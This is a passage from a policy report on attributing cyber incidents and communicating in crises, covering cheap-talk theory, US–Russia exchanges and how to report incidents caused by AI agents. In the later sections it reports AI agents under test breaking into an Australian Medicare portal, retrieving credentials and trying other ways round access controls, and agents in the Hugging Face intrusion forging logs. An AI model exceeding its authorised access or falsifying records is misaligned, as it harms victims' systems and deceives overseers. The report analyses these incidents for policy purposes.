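Outside investigators can test a developer's account, but they depend on the developer for access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack on Hugging Face for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, but only after they had pointed out gaps in earlier data. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained falsified passages, all on a small scale. Because there was so much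 material, they relied heavily on AI agents that they considered often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators found no important omissions beyond those they noted. They also acknowledged that wanting companies to keep inviting outsiders had affected some of their editing decisions.

The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. Anthropic has since agreed to something close to this. Its first agreement with METR runs for eight weeks and lets employees share confidential information. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR's researchers have the same access to internal systems as employees. A foreign government is unlikely to get such access, but it might accept the findings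 of an outsider who had it.

### Proposals for an international attribution body

An international organisation could play the same role for cyberattacks generally. Microsoft argues that nobody can offer a politically neutral analysis of the facts when governments accuse their rivals. It proposed a body of technical experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a study that Microsoft funded, instead proposes a consortium that excludes governments. It would investigate major attacks and publish its evidence, but leave any punishment to others.

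Davis and colleagues wanted to keep governments out of the body because governments often make accusations for political reasons and withhold the evidence to protect their sources and methods. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that reviewed the proposal, adds that member governments would try to steer the body away from cases that might expose their own operations. *Trust and Attribution in Cyberspace* (Droz and Stauffacher, 2018) suggests something more modest, an independent network of organisations that would peer-review attributions.

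Excluding governments would make the attribution body more independent but less well informed. Davis and colleagues accept that it could not solve some cases without secret intelligence. Governments might also ignore its findings. The Internet Governance Project (2019) reported that one European government said states would not accept an attribution body's findings without a treaty. The Project thought a treaty was unlikely and would be slow.

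States have not created such a body, and their reluctance is understandable. The governments with the best intelligence can already investigate attacks themselves, and a public body would limit their freedom to decide when to accuse someone. According to Chen and colleagues, no country that has published its legal position accepts a legal duty to disclose the evidence behind a public accusation. The United Nations is a poor place to negotiate the creation of such a body because it works by consensus, as CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms* points out. A joint American–Chinese study from the Carnegie Endowment found that the two countries also differ over how to settle cyber disputes.

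The body would probably report too late to affect the port's first decisions, as would the review board that Egan and Nie propose. METR's eight-week timeline applies to incidents that the developer has already admitted. Peer review could still help with slower decisions, such as sanctions.

### Grading the reply

The official can grade each reply by how much it should lower the initial 60% suspicion. A worthless reply leaves it near 60%, a useful one cuts it to about 30%, and a strong one brings it below 10%. The grades below are rough judgements.

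| Reply | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "We did not do it" | Worthless | A guilty government would reply in the same way |
| "We cannot share that, for security reasons" | Worthless, but not incriminating | Innocent governments have secrets too |
| "Our AI agents are not allowed to do this" | Worthless | Agents do not always follow their rules |
| "The developer found no misuse", with no details | Worthless | The search may have missed the relevant records |
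| The same finding, with the period, accounts and gaps in the search | Useful | The port can judge what remains unchecked |
| Logs that match the port's own | Useful | A forger would have to match records it does not control |
| A seized server, with the disk's fingerprint sent the same day | Useful | Later tampering would show, but a guilty state could sacrifice the server |
| Attacks that stop soon after a promise | Useful for judging the promise | The stop may weaken the denial |
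| Logs that also match records from a company in another country | Strong | A forger would need to deceive or recruit a separate organisation |
| Joint examination of an early copy of the disk | Strong | A forger could not predict where the port's analysts would look |

If the reply is worthless, the official can first ask for a cryptographic hash of the disk. The hash reveals nothing about the files, so an innocent neighbouring government has little reason to refuse. It also makes any later change to the disk detectable while the two governments argue about who may see the evidence.

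## Judging whether a message is honest

Until the two governments agree on who may examine the disk, the port's official must rely almost entirely on what the neighbour says. The neighbour knows things the official cannot see, such as whether one of its agencies gave an order, how far the software has spread on its networks and how soon it can disconnect the server. Game theorists have found that whether a better-informed party tells the truth depends mostly on what it would gain from lying and what it could lose.

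### When words cost nothing

A message is cheap talk if sending it takes no effort or resources, whether it is true or false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something the receiver does not, and a receiver whose decision affects them both. In the model, when the two want somewhat different things, the sender reports only a range that contains the true figure.

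Suppose the neighbour needs between zero and ten hours to disconnect the server, every figure is equally likely, and only the neighbour knows the real one. The port wants to block the neighbour's traffic for exactly that long. The neighbour is losing trade, so it wants the block to end an hour earlier. If the port trusted exact figures, a neighbour that needed six hours would say five. The port would learn to add an hour, the neighbour would subtract another, and soon the figures would mean nothing.

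But the neighbour can credibly say whether it needs more or less than seven hours. The port then blocks traffic for the middle of the reported range, which is 3.5 hours if the neighbour says "less" and 8.5 hours if it says "more". A neighbour that needs exactly seven hours wants a six-hour block. Both blocks differ from that by 2.5 hours, so it has no reason to prefer either answer. Any other neighbour does better by answering truthfully.

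The closer the two governments' wishes are, the more the neighbour can credibly tell the port. If the neighbour wanted the block to end only 20 minutes early, it could distinguish four ranges instead of two. If it wanted the block to end 2.5 hours early, no message would help the port. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024) explain that the sender can reveal everything and be believed when both sides want the same outcome, but the receiver learns nothing useful when one side's gain is always the other's loss.

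This is why rivals can communicate usefully when they fear the same accident. Suppose the erasing software could spread back to the neighbour's own ports. The neighbour gains 10, in arbitrary units, if false information keeps the port confused, but loses 40 if the software spreads back as a result. It benefits from lying only if the chance of the software spreading back is below 25%. Above 25%, even a guilty neighbour has reason to tell the truth about which machines the software will attack next, even though nobody would punish it for lying.

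The shared fear does not make every claim credible. A guilty government has at least as much reason as an innocent one to claim that an incident was an accident. The official may therefore have good reason to believe the part of a message about stopping the damage and to disregard the part about how the damage started.

### What a lie can cost

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one end of a range. The other end is messages that the receiver can verify, so the sender can keep quiet but cannot lie. Most denials fall in between, because the port cannot check them today but someone may later expose a false one.

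Suppose an attacker gains 10 if the port believes its denial and loses 30 if someone later exposes the lie. If the chance of exposure is 20%, the expected loss is 0.2 × 30 = 6, which is less than the gain, so the attacker lies. If the chance is 50%, the expected loss is 15 and the attacker stops lying. The switch comes at one in three, where the expected loss equals the gain. Other assumptions move that threshold:

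| Assumption | Chance of exposure needed to deter the lie |
|---|---|
| Gain of 10, loss of 30 | 33% |
| Exposure also takes away the gain | 25% |
| The loss comes so late that the attacker counts it at half its value | 67% |
| The port's defences cut the gain to 5 | 17% |

The third row is a problem for cyber incidents because governments have often taken months to name a culprit. An official who expects to leave office before then may give the loss almost no weight.

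An attacker that stops lying may stay silent rather than confess. Suppose an admission is worth −12 because of the sanctions it would bring. At a 50% chance of exposure, a denial is worth 10 − 15 = −5 and silence is worth 0, so the attacker says nothing. Silence would reveal its guilt if innocent governments always replied, but China left calls unanswered even when it was the injured party.

The loss of 30 could come from damage to a state's reputation. *The Might of the Pen* (Sartori, 2002) models diplomacy as cheap talk that states repeat over many disputes. In this model, a state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate and is less likely to get what it wants in the near future, so states often tell the truth so that others will keep believing them. If being believed is worth 3 in each incident, and other governments ignore a known liar for the next ten incidents, a state exposed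 as a liar loses 30.

By the same arithmetic, if only two incidents come up before the others forgive the liar, the attacker loses 6 from exposure and will lie even if it is certain to be found out. Governments that use a channel once a decade therefore have little reason to protect their reputation on it. A government that nobody believes also has little reputation left to lose, although it has little to gain from the port either. It may still issue denials for its own citizens or allies.

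### Acts that a liar would not copy

A costly signal is an act too expensive or risky for a dishonest sender to copy. Fearon (1997) distinguishes two kinds in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. Leaders can tie their hands by making a commitment that their own public will punish them for breaking, or sink costs by doing something expensive in advance, such as mobilising troops. In the model's equilibria, leaders never bluff with either kind. Slantchev argues that military moves do both at once, so theories based only on their expense underrate them as signals.

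These theories explain how a state shows that it cares enough about something to fight for it. The port wants to know whether its neighbour is innocent, so the size of the loss from an act matters less than whether a guilty government would lose more. Suppose the neighbour shuts down a data centre for a day and loses 4 by doing so. A guilty government that gains 10 from being believed would do the same. If the neighbour instead lets the port's analysts examine the data centre, an innocent government still loses 4 from the disruption. A guilty one also runs a 50% risk of losing another 30, which brings its expected loss to 19, so only an innocent government has reason to agree.

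Crisis channels are private, which makes it harder for leaders to bind themselves to a promise, because voters cannot punish them for breaking one they never heard about. A public promise would be more credible, but it would also make it harder for either government to admit a mistake. The neighbour could compromise by publicly announcing that it will report on the server by Friday, while keeping the technical discussion private.

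### The American warning of October 2016

On 31 October 2016, eight days before its presidential election, the United States sent Russia a warning through the cyber channel the two governments had set up in 2013. It was at least the fifth warning that summer and autumn, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*. In August the CIA director, John Brennan, had warned the head of the FSB, Russia's security service. In September President Obama confronted President Putin at a summit in China but was deliberately vague about the consequences. On 7 October the national security adviser, Susan Rice, handed the Russian ambassador a letter from Obama that threatened serious economic harm.

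Also on 7 October, the administration publicly blamed Russia's government for stealing and releasing emails from American political organisations. It said it could not yet attribute the scanning of state election systems to that government, although most of the scanning came from servers operated by a Russian company.

The message of 31 October alluded to this statement and to the scanning. According to NBC Philadelphia, it said in part that "International law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace". Washington added that it would hold Russia to those standards. A senior intelligence official told NBC that the message was "muddled" because it drew no bright line and gave no clear warning about consequences. The official called the Russian reply non-committal.

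The Senate Intelligence Committee counted eight messages in the exchange, four from each side, of which only three had any substance. The United States sent its warning in one and technical information about the hacking in another. In the third, Moscow denied any connection with the activity and said it had also been a victim of some of it.

American officials did not agree on what the choice of channel meant. According to Lawfare, one told reporters that "the fact that we used this channel was part of the messaging", which suggests the choice was meant to convey gravity. Rice told the committee that she did not see it as escalatory. Russia had often complained that Washington was bypassing official channels, and using the link answered that complaint. *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016) points out that the governments had built the link for technical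 questions about intrusions. It says Washington used the link because it wanted the warning in writing, since every word counted, but thought the leaders' hotline too dramatic. A Russian officer could reasonably have taken the message for either an ultimatum or a routine inquiry.

Russian officials described the exchange differently. Oleg Khramov, deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, called the first American message "vaguely-worded" and said it repeated media reports, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Reveals US Appeals for Help in Election Hacking Investigation* (2017). He said a more detailed request with internet addresses followed in early 2017, that Russia gave "exhaustive answers", and that Washington did not follow them up. The Moscow Times also reported that in December 2018 an FSB cyber official offered to publish the whole correspondence if Washington agreed. The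 offer carried little risk for Russia, which could blame Washington if the correspondence stayed unpublished.

People still disagree about whether the warnings worked. In November 2016 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the Russian activity "seemed to have curtailed". Rice believed Russia could have done more and chose not to, though she said nobody could be completely sure. Her deputy, Avril Haines, thought Obama's warning in September had deterred Russia from manipulating the vote itself. But James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said the Russians "weren't deterred from doing anything", because they had mostly finished hacking by then, according to CyberScoop's *Washington believes they stopped Russian hackers with a press release*.

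The Senate Intelligence Committee later had better evidence. In October, Russian military intelligence had visited county websites in Georgia, Iowa and Florida to look for weaknesses. Days before the election, it sent more than 100 emails with malware to Florida election officials and organisations. The release of stolen emails and the covert social media campaign also continued. The committee concluded that the warnings "may or may not have tempered" Russia's conduct.

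Part of the disagreement is about what the warnings were for. They failed if they were meant to make Russia stop. If they were meant to prevent it from altering votes or voter rolls, no one can tell whether they worked, because nobody outside Moscow knows whether Russia ever intended to do that. Russia also faced at least five warnings and a public accusation within three months, so no one can isolate the effect of the message on the cyber channel. That message's clearest result was Russia's denial, which was false if the committee is right about who was behind the activity. Russia had little to lose by denying it, because few people in Washington would have believed anything else it said on the subject.

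The leak to NBC also did some damage. emptywheel's *One Day After Senior Intelligence Official Leaks Details of Red Phone Call* (2016) objected to officials criticising such an exchange in the press. Officials who expect their messages to appear in the news will write them for the public and be less willing to admit their own side's mistakes.

### The REvil arrests

Russia backed its talk with action against a ransomware gang in January 2022. On the 14th the FSB announced it had arrested 14 members of REvil, which had extorted hundreds of millions of dollars. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2022), officers searched more than two dozen addresses and seized 426 million roubles, 500,000 euros, more than $600,000 and 20 "premium cars". The FSB said it had acted on an American request and had informed Washington of the result.

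The request had come through a group of White House and Kremlin experts that Presidents Biden and Putin set up in June 2021, according to MSSP Alert's *REvil Ransomware Arrests*. The United States had been sharing information through that group, and Biden had told Putin that he expected Russia to act on it. DW's *US 'welcomes' Russian arrests of REvil ransomware gang* (2022) reported that, according to an American official, one of the arrested men was responsible for the attack that shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline the previous spring.

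By then Russia had about 100,000 troops near Ukraine. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, called the arrests "ransomware diplomacy" and took them as a signal that Russia would go on cooperating if the United States did not impose severe sanctions over an invasion. Axios' *U.S. confirms Russia arrested REvil ransomware hackers* (2022) reports that the American official said that "in our mind" the arrests had nothing to do with Ukraine, but declined to comment on Russia's motives. Both views may be right, since the United States had asked for action long before and Russia chose when to take it.

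The arrests were a costly signal, but Russia gave up little to send it. Most of the gang's victims were abroad, the state seized the money and cars, and it could release the men whenever it liked. The arrests did prove that Russian authorities could find and arrest such people when they wanted to, which made their earlier inaction look more deliberate. But they were poor evidence of how Russia would behave in general, as it invaded Ukraine six weeks later.

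Cooperation then ended. In April a US National Security Council spokesperson said the working group had not met since the war began, while Khramov said the White House had withdrawn and closed the channel, according to TASS's *US unilaterally shuts down communication channel with Russia on cybersecurity*. By May the case was in trouble. Defence lawyers quoted in CyberScoop's *REvil prosecutions reach a 'dead end,' Russian media reports* (2022) said prosecutors could show only that the suspects had shopped online with card details stolen from two Mexicans living in the United States. One lawyer suggested releasing the men to work for Russia's security services.

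In October 2024 a Russian court sentenced four of the suspects to between 4.5 and 6 years in prison, SecurityWeek reports. Four others later admitted guilt and went free because they had already spent long enough in detention, according to CyberScoop. If the port's neighbour arrests someone, the official should treat the arrest as the start of a case that will require the port's evidence for years.

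### How a dishonest government could use a channel

Some analysts worry that an attacker could use a crisis channel as part of an attack. The Washington Times (2020) interviewed several of them about proposed links between American and Chinese commanders. James Fanell, a former intelligence director of the US Pacific Fleet, feared that China might encourage the Americans to depend on such a link and then not answer it during a crisis. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution warned that hotlines could carry propaganda and deception, and that deepfakes would soon make a reassuring voice even less trustworthy. The article mentions growing evidence that Chinese or Russian forces might be able to fake a call, but gives no example of either doing so.

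There is more evidence for some of these tricks than for others.

| Deceptive use | What the attacker gains | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A false denial | Doubt about who is responsible | Documented, on the American account of 2016 |
| Stalling while an operation finishes | The victim holds back while it waits for a promised answer | Conjecture |
| Letting the line ring | The victim wastes its first minutes trying to get through | Unanswered calls are documented, but their use to cover an attack is conjecture |
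| Drawing out what the victim knows | A list of the traces that the victim has found | Conjecture |
| Flooding the line | The one important message gets lost among hundreds | Conjecture |
| Imitating an official with a synthetic voice | False reassurance, or a false threat | Documented on ordinary messaging apps, conjecture on crisis channels |

The 2016 exchange comes closest to being an example of stalling, because Russia sent a non-committal reply while its hacking continued. But governments often send such replies, and nothing shows that Russia sent this one to gain time.

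Attempts to draw out evidence are just as hard to identify. Anatoly Antonov, as Russia's ambassador in Washington, said that the United States should send its suspicions through official channels with "specific facts and evidence", according to TASS's *US rejecting dialogue on cyber sphere with Russia undermines information security*. A government would ask for that whether it was guilty and wanted to learn how the victim had found it, or innocent and needed the facts to investigate. Russian officials also complained that Washington had not sent enough evidence to convict the REvil suspects. Oleg Shakirov, an independent Moscow analyst, told CyberScoop that this might look like an excuse but was unsurprising because all the victims were abroad.

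In the summer of 2025, the US State Department warned its diplomats that someone had used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing style in messages to several people, including three foreign ministers. The messages were sent on Signal, an ordinary messaging app. A dedicated government link is harder to get into, but an official who cannot reach anyone on it may well use a mobile phone instead.

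### Leaving a liar with nothing to gain

The official first has to establish who is calling. Having no way to check can do harm even when the caller is genuine. The New York Times' *The Perfect Weapon* (2016) describes how the FBI called the Democratic National Committee to warn that hackers were in its network. The technical contractor who took the call did not search very hard, partly because he could not tell whether the caller was a real agent. The FBI kept calling for weeks.

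The simplest defence is to hang up and ring back on a number that the two governments exchanged beforehand. For anything important, the official should also ask for the same message in writing, with a digital signature. The nuclear risk centres in Washington and Moscow have had encrypted email and a separate chat line for coordination since the 1990s, so an officer who hears something alarming by voice can ask colleagues at the other end to confirm it. None of these checks shows that the message is true, because a genuine minister can lie and a duty officer can pass on the lie without knowing it.

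The official should therefore ask for actions, preferably ones that help the port even if the neighbour is lying. Disconnecting the server stops the traffic no matter who rented the server. The REvil arrests took suspected criminals away from their computers, whatever Moscow wanted in return. An insincere statement that the neighbour "takes the matter seriously" does nothing for the port. Each request should include a deadline, such as 18:00 that day, so that the official can see any delay.

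While the call is open, the port's technicians should keep isolating backups, changing passwords and blocking hostile addresses, as they would without the call. This removes most of the reward for stalling. In the earlier example, an attacker facing a 20% chance of exposure would lie to gain 10, because its expected loss was only 6. If the port's defences cut the gain to 5, the same 20% chance is enough to deter it.

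The port can agree to delay retaliation for a fixed number of hours, since it loses little by waiting if its defences stay up. If the caller asks it to lift a block before talks can begin, the official should be suspicious but not certain that the caller is dishonest, because an innocent neighbour whose hospital had lost its connection would ask for the same thing. The port can unblock the hospital's addresses and keep the rest blocked.

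If a neighbour keeps asking for evidence, the port can share it piece by piece. It gives one address and the time of one connection, then waits for the neighbour's matching record before giving another. To guard against a flood of messages, both sides can number each incident and let only listed contacts open a new one. Duty officers would then read messages that follow these rules first and leave the rest for later.

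### Whether silence would be worse

A direct channel is worth having even with a government that lies. Patricia Kim, then at the US Institute of Peace, told the Washington Times that governments need hotlines most when relations are poor, because that is when they are most likely to misread each other. In 2009, when five Chinese vessels shadowed the American ship Impeccable in the South China Sea, the US Pacific command had to go through the embassy in Beijing and the Chinese foreign ministry to reach the Chinese military.

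The theory partly supports Kim. A receiver who knows that a message is worthless can ignore it, so in the simplest models a channel never leaves a careful listener worse off. Aumann and Hart (2003) proved in *Long Cheap Talk* that long conversations can achieve more than a single message, even when only one side has private information and neither side's statements are binding. An official who gives up after the first useless denial may miss what a longer exchange could have produced.

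A specific lie can be more useful than silence because investigators can test it. When Moscow said in 2016 that it had been a victim of some of the same hacking, Washington could have asked which Russian systems were affected and compared the traces with its own. An answer might have exposed the lie or, conceivably, shown that part of the claim was true.

O'Hanlon objects that real officials do not listen so carefully. They may relax after a friendly call or read an insult into a clumsy one, and he thinks a hotline between governments without some mutual respect could make a crisis worse. This is a good argument against relying on a leader's tone of voice in the first hour, but it is much weaker against a written link between technical staff, who can exchange addresses and file fingerprints without having to trust or like each other.

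The break in 2022 shows that cutting off contact can also do harm. The United States had good reasons to stop helping the security services of a government that had just invaded its neighbour, and Russia might have let the REvil suspects off anyway. But the end of cooperation gave Russian prosecutors an excuse for bringing a small case and left Washington without a working group in which to challenge it. In December 2025 Khramov said that cooperation against cybercriminals could resume under a 1999 treaty on legal assistance if Washington wanted it, according to Interfax's *Russia-U.S. cybersecurity cooperation could resume with relevant resolve from Washington* (2025). Russia could make that offer without meaning it, but Washington could test it by sending a request about one server and checking the reply.

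## Reporting an incident caused by an AI agent

A request about one server is useful only if the government that receives it can find out what the server was doing. In several incidents in 2026, the intruder was an AI agent that a company was testing, so the government would have had to ask the company. None of these incidents did damage on the scale of the wiped port, but they show how slowly news of an accident can travel from the people who caused it to the people it affects, even between friendly countries.

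### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release. It asked the model how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The model had trouble finding the figures and got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In a statement largely reproduced in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), OpenAI later said that the model lacked some of the safeguards in its public products and that nobody had authorised what the model did.

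In November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. The table draws mainly on the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). All times are in Canberra time.

| Date | What happened | Who now knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5am | The model entered the portal | Nobody |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documented the access | OpenAI |
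| 10 September, 2:42am | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | Still only OpenAI, as nobody read the email that day |
| 11 September, 2:12pm | Staff opened the email in a daily check of the inbox | The agency's cybersecurity team |
| 15 September | The team confirmed the weakness and told the Australian Cyber Security Centre | The national cyber agency |
| 19 September | The news reached the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator | The centre of government |
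| 22 September | OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing | Officials, in some detail |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident | The public |

Albanese dated the access to 18 June, which is also correct, because it was still the 18th in the United States. The email came 84 days after the access, and OpenAI had documented the incident at least 29 days before the email. The news took nine more days to reach the prime minister's office. Faster handling in Canberra could have saved about a week, and an email in August could have saved a month.

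OpenAI sent its email to an address where the public can report security flaws. That is a normal place to report a flaw, and the email was about a "security vulnerability", so staff first checked whether the flaw was real. But OpenAI was also reporting that its own software had already used the flaw, which made the email an incident notice. The wording may have delayed the response. OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence, yet Services Australia did not ask for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a digest of other outlets' reporting.

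The two sides also had better contacts than this inbox. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and later said Altman did not mention the incident. The company's security team knew about it, though Altman may not have.

On 24 September Albanese spoke to Altman and then held a press conference in New York, where both men were attending the United Nations General Assembly. According to the transcript, the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), he objected to the delay and the use of a public mailbox. He announced a taskforce and said the government would seek advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. The released messages show that government staff had worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

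OpenAI apologised four days later. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone, but had since learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

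### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI waited for the facts, but its account of them still changed. In its email of 10 September, it reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. By 28 September, it had stated publicly that the model had retrieved some. An agency that relied on the email might have left those credentials in use 18 days too long.

The accounts also differed on whether the model had changed anything. Albanese said on 24 September that it had written files to an internal server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's published account at the time did not support this, as it mentioned only aggregate statistics and internal file names. But OpenAI had already told Services Australia privately that the model had created "a small test file" and read it back. OpenAI's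 statement of 28 September said that the model "wrote files".

Even that description may overstate what happened. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, examined archived copies of the portal and suggested that the files might have been chart images, which the portal had long generated whenever a visitor asked for a chart. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told The Record it was unclear whether the incident counted as a hack. Bot Mutiny noted in early October that neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs, so outsiders could not check either account.

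The two sides do agree that there is no evidence the model reached anyone's medical records. They also agree on when OpenAI sent its notice, and most of Albanese's complaint was about that timing.

OpenAI's review also found activity on other Australian sites. The company wrote to the Victorian health department on 10 September, to a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales on 18 September and to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. It said the institute's case had fallen below its threshold for disclosure because the data the agents retrieved seemed to be public. The agents had also tried and failed to get past the institute's access controls. A government might want to hear about failed attempts, particularly if it has found traces of them and is trying to work out which foreign intelligence service was responsible.

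### Hugging Face and other test incidents

The victim was the first to disclose the intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 16 July, Hugging Face reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the intruders were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not yet released. *Communications lessons from the Hugging Face cyberattack* (Taylor and Ruck, 2026) describes both companies' statements from the viewpoint of crisis advisers.

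For those five days, the public knew the kind of attacker but not who was running it. The port's official could easily be in the same position and might be tempted to blame a familiar enemy. If Hugging Face had been a government ministry during a border dispute, five days would have been plenty of time for someone to leak a wrong name to the press.

Hugging Face also had trouble using commercial AI models during its response because their safety filters could not "distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company advised other defenders to choose a capable model in advance and run it on their own machines, which is sensible advice for a national CERT too.

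Taylor and Ruck thought OpenAI's statement was harder for ordinary readers to follow than Hugging Face's, and warned that this can make a company look as if it has something to hide. The two companies worked together on the forensic investigation. OpenAI also began reviewing its earlier tests and found the Australian cases that way. Services Australia therefore learned of its breach partly because another victim had noticed one and disclosed it publicly.

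Other developers have reported similar accidents, including the four break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian committee that the company had looked for unauthorised contact with Australian government systems and found none. Because the company missed transcripts in July, his answer would be more useful if it described what the company had searched.

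Outsiders sometimes notice an incident first. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, linked groups of agents to OpenAI and said the agents had probed the Australian health institute and two American sites in May and June. It also found crude hacking attempts against the websites of the US Education Department and Canada's national library and archive. Officials in both countries reported no sign that the attempts had succeeded.

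### Companies outside the channels

In these cases a company or research lab knew about the incident before any government did. OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended. None of the channels between governments has a role for such a company. CERTs come closest, since some take reports from businesses.

A company whose agent has caused an incident in another country can write to the victim directly, as OpenAI did, or tell its own government and let officials notify the victim. Writing directly is faster and keeps a technical accident out of diplomacy, but the email may reach an inbox that someone checks only once a day, and the recipient may not believe it. A government can vouch for the sender and find the right office, but it may take days to decide what to say. The company may also hesitate to report itself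 to a government that could punish it.

Australia is a close ally of the United States, and its ministers broadly accepted OpenAI's explanation within days. An American company reporting the same accident to a Chinese ministry would have a much harder time. The ministry might suspect a cover story for American intelligence, and officials in Washington might object to a private firm giving Beijing details of a successful break-in. In an essay in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile intent, and recommends stronger communication between China and the United States about major AI incidents.

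It is probably best for the company to write to the victim's CERT and copy its own country's CERT, which then confirms through the official link that the message is genuine. The confirmation can be a single line, because the CERT has to vouch only for the sender's identity, not the technical details. This would not have shortened the 55 days OpenAI took to notice the access, but it might have saved most of the nine days in Canberra.

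Reporting also depends on the company choosing to disclose the incident. Australia is considering a law that would require developers to report AI-related cyber incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee they would welcome one. Complying could be expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for possible incidents. A small company running a downloaded model could not afford such a search and might never learn that its agent had accessed a foreign port's systems.

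### "Our agent did it without orders"

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that Kwon told the committee the models had accessed the Australian sites "in ways they were not directed to". This is easy to believe, since a spy would have little use for spending figures on skin medicines. Marles said the information was "not particularly sensitive" and had since become public. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), he compared the case to an agent climbing a fence that was not very high, and accepted that nobody had asked it to. An agent that is refused access may try another way to reach its goal, and several developers have now seen their models do this.

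A government that sent an agent on purpose could also claim that the agent acted without instructions. This is a convenient excuse because the government admits only what the victim can already prove, such as the address the traffic came from, and denies giving the instruction, which the victim cannot see. Finding the server can disprove a plain denial of involvement, but it doesn't disprove this claim.

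Real accidents also make false claims of an accident more believable. If 5% of break-ins by AI agents were accidents and every culprit claimed an accident, the claim would be true one time in 20. If half were accidents, it would be true half the time, and liars would be much harder to identify. Each time a company honestly discloses an accident, it therefore makes later claims more believable, including false ones.

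An operator can also deliberately cause a break-in without ordering one. An intelligence service could give an agent a harmless-sounding task that it could complete only by breaking in, remove the agent's safeguards and leave it connected to the internet. The service could then show the port an innocent instruction. OpenAI's model also had reduced safeguards and an internet connection, although nothing suggests that the company wanted it to break in. The official should therefore ask both what the operator told the agent to do and what it did to prevent the incident.

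Some kinds of conduct fit an accident better than a deliberate operation.

| Evidence | Why a guilty operator would avoid it | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt disclosure | It would give up access that the victim had not noticed | Wrote at least 29 days after documenting the incident, but before Australia had found it |
| Logs of the task and the agent's actions | They might show the order, or a suspicious gap | Described the task in public and offered evidence to the agency |
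| Shutdown | It would end the operation | Added monitoring, network restrictions and controls to block live internet access |
| Compensation | It would raise the price of the operation | Offered technical support, credits from a $1 billion fund and an Australian taskforce |

Disclosure is the most persuasive of these when the victim has noticed nothing, because an undetected spy has no reason to report the access. OpenAI's email, though late, is therefore good evidence that the access was accidental. Its admission in the Hugging Face case is somewhat weaker evidence, because the victim had already announced the attack and investigators might have traced it to OpenAI.

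Logs are most useful if they include the agent's original task and proof that someone recorded it before the incident. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents forged some logs, so an operator could hand over false records in good faith. The port should therefore ask for records that the agent could not edit, such as the developer's copy of the agent's instructions.

Shutting down the agent shows that the operator can control it now, but is weaker evidence of whether the operator controlled it before. Compensation is the easiest of the four for a rich government to fake. It still helps the victim and makes carelessness expensive, which may matter more in the long run than establishing what the operator intended.

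### Who is responsible in law

At the press conference in New York, a reporter asked Albanese whether a state might be behind the access. The question is partly legal, because international law does not hold a government responsible for everything that happens in its country. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as existing law.

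Under the articles, the conduct of a government body counts as the state's own, even if the body exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. The articles refer to people and institutions, not software, so the simplest reading is that an AI agent is a tool of the officials who deployed it. If the neighbour's intelligence service released the agent that wiped the port, the neighbour would be responsible even if nobody had ordered the wipe or the agent had disobeyed instructions.

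A private company's conduct, by contrast, counts as the state's if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice applied a strict version of this test in 1986, when it considered American support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the rebels, but the court required proof that it had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the alleged abuses took place. By that standard, hosting an AI company, as the United States hosts OpenAI, or giving it a licence is far from enough to make a state responsible for what the company's model does.

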